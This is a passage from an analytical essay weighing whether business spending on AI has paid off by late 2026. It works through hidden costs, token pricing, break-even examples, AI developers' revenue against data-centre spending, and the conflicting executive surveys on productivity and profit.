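The J-curve predicts that gains from AI will take time to show up, so flat figures now could mean either that the gains are delayed or that they will never come. The history of technology offers no clear deadline for deciding which is true. Peck points out that electricity took decades to transform factories, and a defender of AI spending could use that example to postpone judgment almost indefinitely.

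The theory makes other predictions that could turn out false. The first is that companies are making the hidden investment. Among Danish workers whose employers encouraged chatbots in late 2024, only 39% worked for one that provided training. A company that bought licences and changed nothing else has built no intangible capital that could raise its profits later.

The unmeasured investment must also be large enough and keep growing. By the formula, it must rise by an amount equal to 1% of output to hide one percentage point of TFP growth, and by that much again to hide another point the next year. After ten years, companies would be putting an extra 10% of output into training and reorganisation every year, and they would need still more to offset the growing contribution from the capital they had already built. The J-curve can therefore explain a few years of disappointing growth much more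 easily than a few decades of it.

Companies that invested early should also pull ahead first. Humlum and Vestergaard think some organisations may still be at the low point of the curve, which is reasonable two years after ChatGPT's launch. But suppose some firms retrained their staff and redesigned their work in 2023 and 2024, then stopped increasing that spending. If by 2028 they still perform no better than similar firms that did neither, that would be strong evidence against the theory, unless competition had forced them to pass the gains on to customers, in which case their prices should have fallen.

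Finally, the gains should spread across industries. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Çakır Melek and Miller, 2026) found that a small set of industries accounts for most of the recent pickup in American productivity growth, and that AI adoption explains little of which industries drove it. The paper notes that gains may appear first among early adopters and broaden later. If adoption keeps rising and the gains stay in the same few industries, the early-adopter explanation will become much less plausible.

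A company can apply much of this test to itself. It needs to record the hours spent on training and redesign, and decide in advance which result it expects and by when. Otherwise, a manager who wants to keep the project can always say it is still at the bottom of the curve.

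## What AI costs its buyers and earns its sellers

A company that records its hours of training and redesign will usually find that the AI supplier's invoice is only part of the cost. These are the main costs of a tool in daily use:

| Cost | What the company pays for | What makes it grow |
|---|---|---|
| Licences | Access for each member of staff | Number of staff, whether or not they use the tool |
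| Tokens | Text that the model reads and writes | Number and length of tasks, choice of model |
| Integration | Connections to the company's own software | Number and age of the systems |
| Data work | Finding, cleaning and updating the files the tool relies on | State of the records, how often they change |
| Training | Courses and time away from normal work | Number of staff, how often the tools change |
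| Checking | Staff time spent reviewing output | Amount of output, how far staff trust it |
| Errors | Corrections, refunds and lost customers | Number of mistakes that get past the checks |

Suppliers usually bill only for licences and tokens. The other costs are mostly hidden in salaries and general IT budgets, so a company that counts only what suppliers bill will overstate its return.

The latest models' work still needs checking. In *Our latest work*, the research group Epoch AI describes a November 2026 test in which it gave six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it sets for employees.

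AI can also reduce what companies spend on other software. In McKinsey's 2026 survey, 32% of respondents said their organisations had decided against buying at least one software product or feature because they could build it themselves with coding agents. This saves money only if building and maintaining their own version costs less than buying the product.

### Why bills rise while prices fall

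Suppliers increasingly charge for use as well as access. Sacra's company profile, *Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic's self-service plan for companies starts at $20 per person per month, with tokens charged on top. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that the number of Microsoft Copilot customers using credits under usage-based billing grew by more than 75% between July and September 2026. Under this kind of billing, a company pays less for idle licences, but its bill has no limit unless it sets one.

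The price of a given level of AI ability is falling fast. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given score on a benchmark, a standard test of AI ability, falls about 13-fold a year. The rate varies widely by test. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier research that found a 24.5-fold yearly fall on one mathematics test and a 3.2-fold fall on another.

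At 13-fold, a job that costs $1 today would cost 8 cents in a year. But companies rarely go on buying the same ability. They switch to newer models and give them longer jobs, and under usage-based billing all of this counts:

bill = number of tasks × tokens per task × price per token

Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Fable 5.1, for more demanding work, costs $10 and $50. A question that takes Sonnet 2,000 tokens to read and 500 to answer costs just under one cent. An agent that repairs a software fault may read the same files many times, run tests and start again. If it reads 3 million tokens and writes 100,000, the job costs $7 with Sonnet and $35 with Fable, before any discount for text the model has already read. Two such jobs every working day with Fable would cost about $1,500 a month, or 50 times the price of a Copilot licence.

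Michael Chui of McKinsey says that companies' token use has grown faster than the price per token has fallen. Anthropic's accounts are consistent with this. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced the company's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion.

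That $600 million is only about 5% of the second quarter's revenue. If customers' prices were falling 13-fold a year, they would nearly halve every quarter. Most customers therefore seem to have used the progress to get better models rather than lower bills.

Uber used its entire annual AI budget in four months, and the consultancy Accenture asked staff to stop using AI for basic tasks as costs rose sharply, according to ITPro's *A striking finding this year is the gap between individual gains*. At that pace, Uber would have spent three times its budget by the end of the year. The overrun is good evidence that Uber underestimated how much its staff would use AI, but it doesn't show whether the AI was useful.

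Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) repeats a more dramatic but less credible story, from an AI consultant, about a client that accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in one month. Even in the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's revenue averaged only $3.9 billion a month, so that client would have supplied about an eighth of it.

One in five of McKinsey's respondents said running costs had led their organisation to limit its use of AI. The share was highest in technology, at 25%. The organisations that reported the largest benefits from AI were about three times as likely as others to have limited their use of coding agents for this reason, probably because they use them more. Still, 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest more in AI over the next year.

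### A break-even example

In an invented support department, a person handles a request for $6. An AI attempt costs $0.50. When the AI fails, somebody has to read the exchange, apologise and solve the problem, which costs $7. If the AI resolves a share *p* of requests, the average cost per request is

$0.50 + (1 − p) × $7

This equals $6 when *p* is about 21%. The AI can fail at nearly four in five requests without losing the company money, because each success saves $5.50 and each failure adds only $1.50 to what the company would have paid anyway.

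But this assumes that somebody notices every failure. Perhaps the AI tells 5% of customers something wrong that sounds right, such as that they can return a product when they can't, and each of these answers costs $40 in refunds and lost custom. The company now breaks even when the AI resolves 45% of requests correctly and visibly fails at the other 50%:

$0.50 + (50% × $7) + (5% × $40) = $6

The manager would probably see a success rate of 50%, because the unnoticed mistakes look like successes. The next table shows how the break-even point changes and what would happen if the AI itself were free.

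| Requests with an unnoticed wrong answer | Share the AI must resolve correctly at $0.50 an attempt | Same, if attempts were free |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 21% | 14% |
| 2% | 31% | 24% |
| 5% | 45% | 38% |
| 10% | 69% | 61% |

Cutting unnoticed mistakes from 5% to 2% helps this company more than getting the AI for free would. If they reach about 14%, the company can't break even, however well the AI does on everything else. For a manager who has never had anyone reread a sample of closed requests, finding these mistakes is probably more important than negotiating lower token prices.

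If the AI resolves 70% of requests correctly and makes unnoticed mistakes on 5%, the average cost per request is $4.25, a saving of $1.75 before setup costs. If integration, data work and training cost $350,000, a company with 100,000 requests a year would save $175,000 annually and recover the setup costs in two years. With 20,000 requests a year, it would need ten years, and would almost certainly have replaced the system by then. These savings depend on the company paying for fewer hours of human work.

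### What customers are spending

Companies don't publish calculations like this for most of their AI tools, so defenders of the technology often point to what customers pay. They argue that businesses wouldn't keep buying more AI if it were worthless.

The spending is real. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports Anthropic's results from its filing to go public. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) compiles press reports of the figures OpenAI gave investors.

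| July to September 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10 billion |
| Growth since the previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Revenue compared with a year earlier | 12 times | Almost 3 times |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
| Operating result with stock pay included | Loss of $0.6 billion | Loss of about $13.5 billion |

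The last figure for OpenAI adds $2.6 billion of stock pay, according to *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* in the Chinese financial outlet 金融界 (2026). Anthropic's adjusted profit also leaves out donations. Anthropic blamed its operating loss mainly on $5 billion of computing power rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and a $2 billion charge for matching employees' gifts to charity. Its net loss was far larger, at $23.3 billion, most of it an accounting charge for a rise in the value of its convertible notes. These figures provide little information about Anthropic's customers.

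The two revenue figures aren't quite comparable. When a customer buys Claude through a cloud company such as Amazon, Anthropic counts the full price as revenue, whereas OpenAI counts only its share of some sales through partners. If a customer pays $100 and the cloud company keeps $20, Anthropic's method gives $100 and OpenAI's gives $80. So Anthropic's lead is probably smaller than it looks.

AI sellers depend more on businesses than on people who use chatbots at home. OpenAI's president said in November that enterprise sales now bring in most of the company's revenue, according to *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026). At Anthropic, more than 11,900 customers had each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year, and together they supplied 74% of its revenue.

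Microsoft's revenue from Copilot is harder to estimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Cloud Services Surpass $100B* (2026) reports that Copilot "grew 20 million paid users last quarter", which could mean the total or the increase. If 20 million is the total and everyone pays the $30 monthly list price, Copilot brings in $1.8 billion a quarter. Redmond's *Microsoft Cloud Powers FY27 Q1 Results* (2026) puts Microsoft's cloud revenue at $63.9 billion for July through September, so Copilot's share would be less than 3%. Discounts would make that share smaller, but it could be much larger if 20 million is only the increase.

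### What renewals and rising use show

Anthropic reports net revenue retention of about 900%. This measure usually compares what a group of customers spends now with what the same customers spent a year earlier, so a group that spent $1 million then would spend about $9 million now. This is strong evidence that AI companies do not depend on new customers who try the product once and leave.

The retention figure is weaker evidence about the typical customer. If ten companies spend $1 million each, then nine leave and the tenth raises its spending to $90 million, retention is also 900%. Anthropic's revenue is far less concentrated than that, but its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of it in the first nine months of 2026.

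The way customers pay strengthens the argument, because those who could leave and don't must think they are getting something for their money. About 79% of Anthropic's revenue in those nine months came from use rather than subscriptions, and a company can usually stop using tokens much faster than it can get out of a yearly licence. It can often switch suppliers too. When Anthropic launched a product that competed with Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, Spellbook moved much of its spending to OpenAI.

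The person who uses the tokens seldom pays for them. An engineer will use a tool that makes the day less tedious whether or not the company earns anything extra. Some of McKinsey's respondents also said that employees' use of AI counts in performance reviews, which gives staff a reason to use it even for jobs where it doesn't help. ITPro links some firms' large bills to "tokenmaxxing", the trend of using as many tokens as possible.

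The managers who set the budget may not know the return either. Only 37% of McKinsey's respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, so many of the 60% who expect to invest more are presumably doing so because they hope for results or fear falling behind. That can be sensible, but an outsider can learn far more from a renewal when the company measured the results first or kept the tool through a round of budget cuts.

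Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who broke its usage policy or commercial terms.

### Would customers pay the full price?

Spending on AI would also be weak evidence of its value if suppliers charged less than their products cost to run. A company that pays $1 for a service that costs $2 to run might not be willing to pay $2 for it.

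Anthropic's customers seem, on average, to pay more than the cost of the computing they use. The company's revenue in the third quarter was 1.72 times its spending on computing and infrastructure, and that spending covers more than serving customers. Some customers, especially heavy users on flat subscriptions, could still be getting far more computing than they pay for.

OpenAI's case is less clear. Excluding stock-based pay, it spent about $2.09 for every dollar it took in. Some of that money went to developing future models, so the loss doesn't prove that it sells each answer below cost. That development still has to be funded, though, and for now investors are funding it. They are still willing to fund Anthropic too, which priced its shares at $83 in November in an offering that would raise about $79 billion for the company before fees (Anthropic, 2026).

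If that money ran out and OpenAI's customers had to cover all of its costs, prices would have to rise to about 2.1 times their current level, assuming usage stayed the same. Each AI attempt to resolve a request at the invented support department would then cost $1.05. With 5% unnoticed mistakes, the AI would have to resolve 53% of requests correctly to break even, instead of 45%. A department that manages 70% would still save $1.20 per request, but a company whose savings barely cover its AI bill today would have to cut back or stop.

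Such a price rise may never come, because rival suppliers and cheaper computing push prices down. Matt Rogers, who runs the company Mill, told Axios that some open models, which customers can run without paying the developer, are as good as the expensive ones. Even so, a buyer can do this calculation in a few minutes, and it shows which uses of AI are clearly worth paying for and which depend on a discount.

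### When AI companies are each other's customers

Some AI sales are to other AI companies. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI paid Microsoft $10 billion, according to dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026). That is about 11% of Microsoft's revenue, and as much as OpenAI took in from all its customers. Adding Microsoft's AI sales to OpenAI's therefore counts a lot of the same activity twice.

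Microsoft is also one of OpenAI's main backers. In 2025 OpenAI had revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, and nearly half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Google invests in Anthropic, which has committed to spend at least $121 billion on Google's cloud. When a cloud company invests $1 billion in an AI developer and the developer spends it on that company's computers, the cloud company reports $1 billion in sales, even if the developer's customers have gained nothing from AI.

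This is a good reason to ignore the revenue cloud providers earn from AI developers when asking whether AI has paid off for its users, but not to dismiss what banks pay Anthropic. Cases in between are harder to judge, such as a software company that builds Claude into its own product. Its payments to Anthropic are evidence of value only if its own customers keep paying after the novelty wears off.

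### Revenue against data centres

Four companies are paying for most of this computing power. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) lists their plans for capital spending, which is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers.

| Company | Planned capital spending in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion |
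| Meta | $135–145 billion |
| Total | $720–740 billion |

Between July and September, their capital spending was over $210 billion, while Anthropic and OpenAI together took in about $27 billion in revenue. That is nearly $8 of capital spending for every dollar of revenue.

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia estimated that such spending needs $600 billion in revenue. He started with $150 billion, the yearly rate that Nvidia's chip sales were expected to reach by the end of 2024. He doubled it to cover the other costs of a data centre, such as buildings and energy, then doubled it again so that the companies using the chips could earn a 50% margin.

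The same sum can now start from capital spending, which already includes both chips and buildings:

1. The midpoint of the four companies' plans is $730 billion.
2. A typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to run, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Five years of running costs therefore add about 12%, which brings the total to roughly $820 billion.
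3. Doubling that for a 50% margin gives about $1.6 trillion.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue from the third quarter comes to $108 billion over a full year, or about 7% of that.

The gap is smaller than it looks. Some of the money goes on warehouses and ordinary computing, and the two developers are far from the only companies earning money from AI. Google sells its own models, Microsoft sells Copilot, and Meta uses AI to choose which adverts people see. A data centre also earns money for several years. If it lasts five, a single year's spending needs about $330 billion of revenue a year, not $1.6 trillion. But if the companies spend as much every year, they will eventually be paying for five years' worth of data centres at once and will need the full $1.6 trillion annually.

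Whether the two developers can reach $1.6 trillion in combined revenue depends almost entirely on how fast they grow. Their combined revenue rose by 48% in the latest quarter, and at that pace it would pass $1.6 trillion in about seven quarters. At 50% a year, still remarkable growth for companies of this size, it would take nearly seven years. Anthropic's quarterly growth has already slowed from 144% to 47%.

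Anthropic has committed to spend $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due in the next 12 months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The $70 billion is slightly more than a year's revenue at the company's third-quarter rate. Investors are also nervous about the cloud companies. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Wall Street wipes $1 trillion from the stock market*, links a sharp fall in technology shares to the way this spending reduces cash flow.

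### Why buyers and sellers can have opposite results

None of these sums shows whether customers have gained, because customers can benefit even when the seller loses money. For example, an AI developer might charge $35 for a job that uses $25 of computing, then spend another $20 per job on its next model, losing $10 on each job. A customer who would otherwise have paid a contractor $200 still saves $165, less the cost of checking the work.

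If the cloud companies have built too many data centres, customers could benefit. Many owners would rent out their expensive computers cheaply rather than leave them idle. Shareholders would lose a great deal of money, but customers such as small accountancy firms would pay less for AI. The customers most at risk would be those that had built their operations around a supplier that went bankrupt or suddenly raised its prices.

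A supplier can also profit when the buyer gets little or nothing in return. The hypothetical firm with 1,000 staff spends half of its $360,000 licence bill on people who never use the tool. Those licences are probably among the supplier's most profitable, because idle users need hardly any computing. Usage-based billing removes that waste, but a supplier that charges by the token still gets paid when its agent tries the same job ten times and a person has to finish it.

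## What executives say about profit and productivity

An AI seller's revenue doesn't show whether its customers gained, so researchers have surveyed the customers' executives. Their answers seem to conflict. In 2025, three in four leaders at large American companies reported positive returns on AI, according to the Wharton business school's publication Knowledge at Wharton. Between November 2025 and January 2026, 89% of executives in four countries told Yotzov and colleagues that AI hadn't affected their firm's productivity. In McKinsey's survey of May and June 2026, 37% of respondents said AI had added to their organisation's operating profit.

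The invented firm with 1,000 staff could have contributed to all three figures. The $15,000 it had left after paying for licences is a positive return. Its finance director might count that as a contribution to EBIT or ignore it as too small. The director would probably report no effect on sales per employee, because one large order could change that figure by more than the 0.4% gain.

### Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries

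Yotzov and colleagues asked executives in all four countries the same questions. Central banks run the American, British and German surveys, and Macquarie University runs the Australian one. The American and British surveys recruit executives by telephone and don't pay them. Almost two thirds of the British respondents are finance chiefs, who should know their firm's sales and staffing well.

The executives reported how AI had affected "the volume of sales per employee" over the past three years and what effect they expected over the next three. They answered similar questions about the number of employees.

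| | No effect on productivity so far | Average productivity gain, past three years | Expected productivity gain, next three years | Expected change in employment, next three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 91% | 0.24% | 2.25% | −1.19% |
| Britain | 89% | 0.29% | 1.86% | −1.36% |
| Germany | 91% | 0.24% | 0.87% | −0.06% |
| Australia | 79% | 0.49% | 0.92% | +0.05% |
| All four | 89% | 0.29% | 1.44% | −0.68% |

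The last row weights each country by its number of responses. About two fifths came from German firms and only about a sixth from American firms, so the expected gain of 1.44% is well below what weighting by the size of each economy would give. The past gain would hardly change, because the American and German figures for it are the same.

The 89% includes firms that don't use AI. If none of those firms reported an effect, the 11% that did were all among the 69% that use AI. In that case, about 16% of AI users reported an effect, and about five in six had noticed no change in sales per employee.

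Many executives had had little time to notice an effect. The three-year period began in late 2022, when ChatGPT came out, but the share of British firms using any AI rose from 61% to 71% during 2025 alone. The definition of AI also included robotics and older kinds of machine learning, so some of the 0.29% may not come from generative AI.

British information and communications firms reported an average gain of 0.8%, professional and scientific firms 0.5%, and construction firms roughly zero. These differences are plausible, and workers' estimates of the time they save follow a similar pattern.

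Yotzov and colleagues also checked the panels against other data. British firms' reported sales and staff numbers closely match their published accounts. Over about ten years, the growth that American and British executives reported rose and fell with national sales and employment. The charts of national growth are weaker evidence than they look, because the researchers rescaled the survey data to have the same average and spread as the official figures. Still, these checks make it unlikely that the respondents are careless or unusual. They can't show whether executives are right about AI, because company accounts don't report its effect separately.

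### How five answers became an average

Executives chose from five answers: a large gain (more than 5%), a small gain (less than 5%), no effect, a small loss, or a large loss. Yotzov and colleagues counted every large effect as 7.5%, every small one as 2.5%, and "no effect" as zero.

For the next three years, 12% of firms expected a large productivity gain, 25% a small one and 60% none, which leaves about 3% that expected a loss. If those losses were all small, the average is

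(12% × 7.5) + (25% × 2.5) − (3% × 2.5) = 1.45%

This is almost exactly the published 1.44%. But the same answers fit many other averages, depending on where the firms lie within each band:

| A small effect counts as | A large effect counts as | Average expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6% | 0.9% |
| 2.5% | 7.5% | 1.45% |
| 4% | 15% | 2.7% |

A firm that expects to gain 6% and one that expects to gain 60% both enter the paper's average as 7.5%. If a few firms gain enormously, the average will miss most of their gains. The paper's confidence intervals don't cover this uncertainty, because they only allow for the chance that a different sample of firms would have answered differently.

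It can also miss very small gains, so "no effect" should be read as "no effect large enough to notice". If each of the 89% that reported no effect had gained 0.4%, like the invented firm, the average gain over the past three years would be about 0.65%, more than twice the published figure. But executives could just as easily overlook small losses, so this isn't a reason to revise the estimate upwards.

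Sales per employee also misses some of the ways AI can raise profit. When Domino's replaced an outside consulting team with cheaper AI agents, the switch should have raised its profit slightly without changing its sales or number of employees. An executive there could therefore report a good return on the agents but no effect on productivity.

Nearly half of the 1.44% productivity gain that executives expect across the four countries comes from employing fewer people, and in Britain the share is almost three quarters. Yotzov and colleagues add the expected changes in productivity and employment to get the implied change in output, which is a rise of 0.76% for the four countries together. British executives who expected employment to fall thought about two thirds of the reduction would come from hiring less and the rest from more people leaving.

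### McKinsey's unchanged 37%

McKinsey asked about profit directly, but it asked people at every level. Of the respondents who used AI in their own jobs, 44% were top executives and 28% were mid-level managers or had no managerial role. A mid-level manager may know whether AI speeds up the team's work, but will often have to guess whether it has changed the whole organisation's EBIT.

The share who attributed at least some EBIT to AI was about the same as in 2025. Meanwhile, the share of AI-using organisations scaling it across the enterprise rose from 38% to 44%, and more of them used it in at least three business functions.

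The measure may partly explain why the 37% hasn't changed. A company that earned $1 million from AI last year and $50 million this year counts once in both surveys, so profits could have grown without raising the share. But if that were common, more companies would probably have reached McKinsey's higher threshold of at least 5% of EBIT and "significant" value from AI. The share that reaches it has stayed flat too, at about 6%.

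Sampling error could hide a small rise, because with samples of this size the difference between two years' results is uncertain by at least three percentage points. Organisations that began scaling AI in the past year may also need more time to earn anything from it. The flat result is therefore decent evidence that the share of companies profiting from AI isn't rising quickly, but much weaker evidence about total profit.

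Respondents were more positive about particular departments. Of those whose organisations used AI in supply chain management, 41% said it had cut costs there over the past year, and of those whose organisations used it in marketing and sales, 37% said it had raised revenue there. Most of the reported cost savings were 10% or less. If a department accounts for 1% of a company's costs, a 10% saving there lowers total costs by only 0.1%. The department's head may also not subtract the cost of the AI from the saving if it comes out of the IT budget.

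### The habits of 92 high performers

McKinsey calls the 92 respondents above its higher threshold "AI high performers". They were twice as likely as the other 1,429 respondents at AI-using organisations to say that senior leaders were committed to AI and that the organisation had a process for measuring AI's impact. They were more than twice as likely to report spending over 15% of the technology budget on AI. Nearly three quarters said their organisation had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of the others.

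It is tempting to conclude that a company should redesign its workflows if it wants to profit from AI. Turning the percentages into approximate numbers of respondents makes the evidence easier to judge:

| | Redesigned workflows | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| High performers | 68 | 24 |
| Everyone else | 357 | 1,072 |
| Share who are high performers | 16% | 2% |

These numbers are rough because McKinsey weights its answers by country, but the association is strong: respondents who reported a redesign were about seven times as likely to be high performers as those who didn't. Still, 84% of those who reported a redesign, or 357 respondents, were not high performers. Readers who see only the high performers' habits will miss this group, which also did what the advice recommends.

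Redesigning work could be associated with profit without causing it. A company that makes money from its first AI tools has the cash and confidence to rebuild more of its operations around them, so the profit may have come first. This is even clearer for higher spending on AI, since successful projects tend to get larger budgets. A third factor may also cause both the redesign and the profit. A software company with tidy data and good managers will find it easier to redesign its work and earn money from AI than a chain of care homes will.

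The same person also reported both the habits and the result. Someone enthusiastic about AI may call a modest change in procedure a "fundamental" redesign and also credit AI with 5% of EBIT. McKinsey didn't check either answer against accounts. This bias is more likely because the group is defined partly by the respondent's opinion that the value was significant.

In last year's survey, 55% of high performers reported redesign, so 45% had reached the threshold without it. This is slight evidence that redesign isn't essential, but those companies may have had unusually simple uses for AI, and the 55% is imprecise because there were so few respondents.

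A company with many similar branches could test the advice properly by giving them all the same AI tools, randomly choosing half to redesign their work, and comparing profits after a year or two, after subtracting the cost of the redesign. Until someone does this, the high performers are a useful source of ideas to test. McKinsey also has an interest in the conclusion, because it sells help with the kind of transformation its high performers report.

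### Surveys that found larger gains

Wharton researchers and GBK Collective, a marketing consultancy, produced the report covered by Knowledge at Wharton. They surveyed more than 800 senior leaders at American companies with over 1,000 employees and at least $50 million in revenue. Three quarters reported positive returns, and 88% planned to spend more on AI in the following year.

More than 70% said they were implementing ROI metrics, so many of the answers may be based on a calculation, but it may count every saved hour as money, as in the invented firm's 317%. A leader who has just approved a larger AI budget also has a motive to believe that the last one paid off. Stefano Puntoni, who co-wrote the report, advises taking it "with a pinch of salt" because the companies supplied no hard data, but he thinks it is a good guide to how leaders feel about the technology.

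A survey with less obvious self-interest behind it also found much larger gains than Yotzov and colleagues did. Baslandze and colleagues describe it in an article for the Japanese research institute RIETI. It covered 734 senior financial executives, mostly finance chiefs, at American companies. The executives reported that AI investment had raised labour productivity by an average of 1.8% in 2025, and they expected a gain of 3.0% in 2026. American executives in Yotzov and colleagues' four-country survey reported a gain of 0.24% over three years.

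The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta helps run both American surveys, so a sponsor's commercial interest can't explain the gap between their results. Different averaging methods may explain some of it. A few enormous gains can raise a simple average a lot, whereas the four-country survey counts any gain above 5% as 7.5%. But even under that rule, an average of 1.8% would require at least 24% of firms to report a large gain, or 72% to report a small one. Only about 9% of the American firms in the four-country survey reported any effect. The two groups of executives must have differed considerably, or understood the questions very differently.

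The median firm in the finance chiefs' survey had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026. That is about $300 per employee, less than the list price of a year of Copilot. The mean was $8.3 million because a few very large companies planned to spend far more. If the 1.8% gain is real, it would be an excellent return on $300 per employee.

### Comparing the surveys

The Census Bureau asked American businesses how AI had affected their total employment over the previous six months. According to Tabarrok, 95.7% of the answers from November 2025 to February 2026 were "no change".

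| Survey | Respondents | Question | Period | Result | Sponsor's interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yotzov and colleagues | Nearly 6,000 executives in four countries | Effect of AI on sales per employee | Past three years | 89% report none | Central banks and universities, no AI products to sell |
| McKinsey | 1,719 people at all job levels, 97 countries | Whether AI contributed to EBIT | Survey in May and June 2026 | 37% report some contribution | Sells consulting on AI |
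| Knowledge at Wharton | Over 800 senior leaders at large American companies | Returns on AI investment | Survey in 2025 | Three in four report positive returns | One partner is a marketing consultancy |
| Finance chiefs' survey described by RIETI | 734 American financial executives | Labour productivity gain from AI investment | 2025 | Average of 1.8% | Universities and central banks are among the organisers |
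| Census Bureau, reported by Tabarrok | American businesses | Effect of AI on total employment | Past six months | 95.7% report no change | Government statistics |

The widest gap among the American results is between the Wharton survey's three in four and the 9% of American firms in the four-country survey that reported an effect on sales per employee. Including firms that don't use AI explains little of this gap. About 78% of the American firms in the four-country survey used AI, so even if every reported effect came from them, only 12% of users reported one. Company size can't explain much more, because that survey's American results already give large companies most of the weight.

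The remaining explanations are the questions asked and the people who answered them. A return is positive if the gain exceeds the cost, and AI tools can cost so little that a gain too small to see in a company's sales will cover them. Leaders in the Wharton survey also seem to use AI more. Nearly half of them used it every day, whereas 69% of the executives in the four-country survey used it for an hour a week or less, or not at all. Daily users may know more about AI's benefits, but they may also rate those benefits more highly than the company's accounts justify.

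As a consultancy, McKinsey can benefit from a survey showing that most companies have bought AI and most employees like it, but few organisations have worked out how to earn much from it. A seller of AI software would rather report that nearly everybody profits. McKinsey's interest is a reason to look harder at the advice that comes with the figures, but not to think it altered them, since they agree fairly well with other evidence.

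### Where the answers agree

The surveys agree most on large gains, which seem to be rare. About 6% of McKinsey's respondents attribute at least 5% of EBIT to AI. In the four-country survey, 11% of firms reported any effect on productivity. The average effect was 0.29% across all firms, which works out to 2.6% among the firms that reported one. The researchers counted each large gain as 7.5%, so most of the effects must have been small. The main evidence that large gains are more common is the finance chiefs' average of 1.8%, though a minority of very large answers could produce that figure.

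Executives also agree that AI has had little overall effect on employment. More than 90% of firms in the four-country survey reported no effect over three years, and the average effect was zero. Two thirds of McKinsey's respondents at organisations that use AI reported little or no change in the past year. The Census result is almost the same as two years earlier, when 94.6% reported no change, although many more businesses now use AI. The finance chiefs expected employment to fall by less than 0.4% in 2026, with cuts at large firms and slight growth at small ones.

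How many companies have made a small gain is still disputed. A reasonable starting estimate could be anywhere from a tenth, counting only companies with visible changes in sales per employee, to three quarters, if leaders define a return for themselves. Companies could narrow the range by telling surveyors which costs they counted and what happened to the time saved.

### How well executives predict AI's effects

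In every survey that asked about future effects, executives expected them to be larger than those they had seen so far. In the four-country survey, American executives expected a productivity gain over the next three years that was more than nine times the gain they reported for the past three.

McKinsey's surveys offer the most direct test of such predictions, though for jobs rather than profit. Respondents overestimated both job cuts and job growth. In mid-2025, 32% of those at organisations using AI expected it to reduce the total workforce by at least 3% within a year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. Similarly, 13% expected AI to increase the workforce, and only 8% reported that it had.

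A different mix of respondents probably doesn't explain the gap between predicted and actual cuts, because McKinsey found the same pattern among the 552 people who answered in both years. The second survey took place ten or eleven months after the first, so a few of the predicted cuts may not have happened yet, but that can't explain a gap of more than half. Even so, 39% of respondents now expect a reduction in the coming year.

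Yotzov and colleagues trust executives' forecasts more. They compared thousands of predictions of a firm's sales and employment growth with what happened a year later, and describe the forecasts as accurate. Firms that expected to grow faster did tend to grow faster, but the forecasts exaggerated the differences between firms by about a factor of two. The published slopes are 0.49 for sales and 0.47 for employment, so if one executive predicted ten points more sales growth than another, the difference a year later averaged about five points.

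Predicting AI's effect is also harder than predicting sales, because executives can't look up what sales would have been without AI. They can learn from a wrong sales forecast when the year's figures come in, but they can be wrong about AI's effect for years without finding out.

British executives' expectations for AI have grown faster than the results they report. Between early 2025 and the following winter, the productivity gain they expected over the next three years rose from 1.5% to 1.9%, and the job losses they expected rose from 0.8% to 1.4%. Their firms' reported productivity gain over the previous three years was still only 0.29%. Better models could justify some of the rise in expectations.

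Yotzov and colleagues also asked about 3,000 American workers, who expected AI to raise productivity by 0.9% and employment by 0.5% over three years. American executives expected productivity to rise by about 2.3% and employment to fall by 1.2%. Executives know more about hiring plans, but workers may know more about how well the tools work. Neither group has an established record of forecasting AI's effects on productivity and employment.

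Executives increasingly mention AI when discussing productivity improvements with investors, according to the St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026), even though its effects aren't clear in aggregate data. Fortune's *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity* (2026) describes a study that found no measurable link between management's optimism about AI and productivity. An executive's confident forecast is therefore poor evidence that the firm will become more productive.

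If the productivity forecasts are as exaggerated as the job-cut forecasts in McKinsey's survey were, the expected 1.4% gain would shrink to about 0.6%. This adjustment is crude, because the productivity figure is the size of a gain and the job-cut figure is a share of respondents. But 0.6% would still be about twice the gain that executives reported for the previous three years, so their predictions could be much too high and they could still be right that gains will grow.

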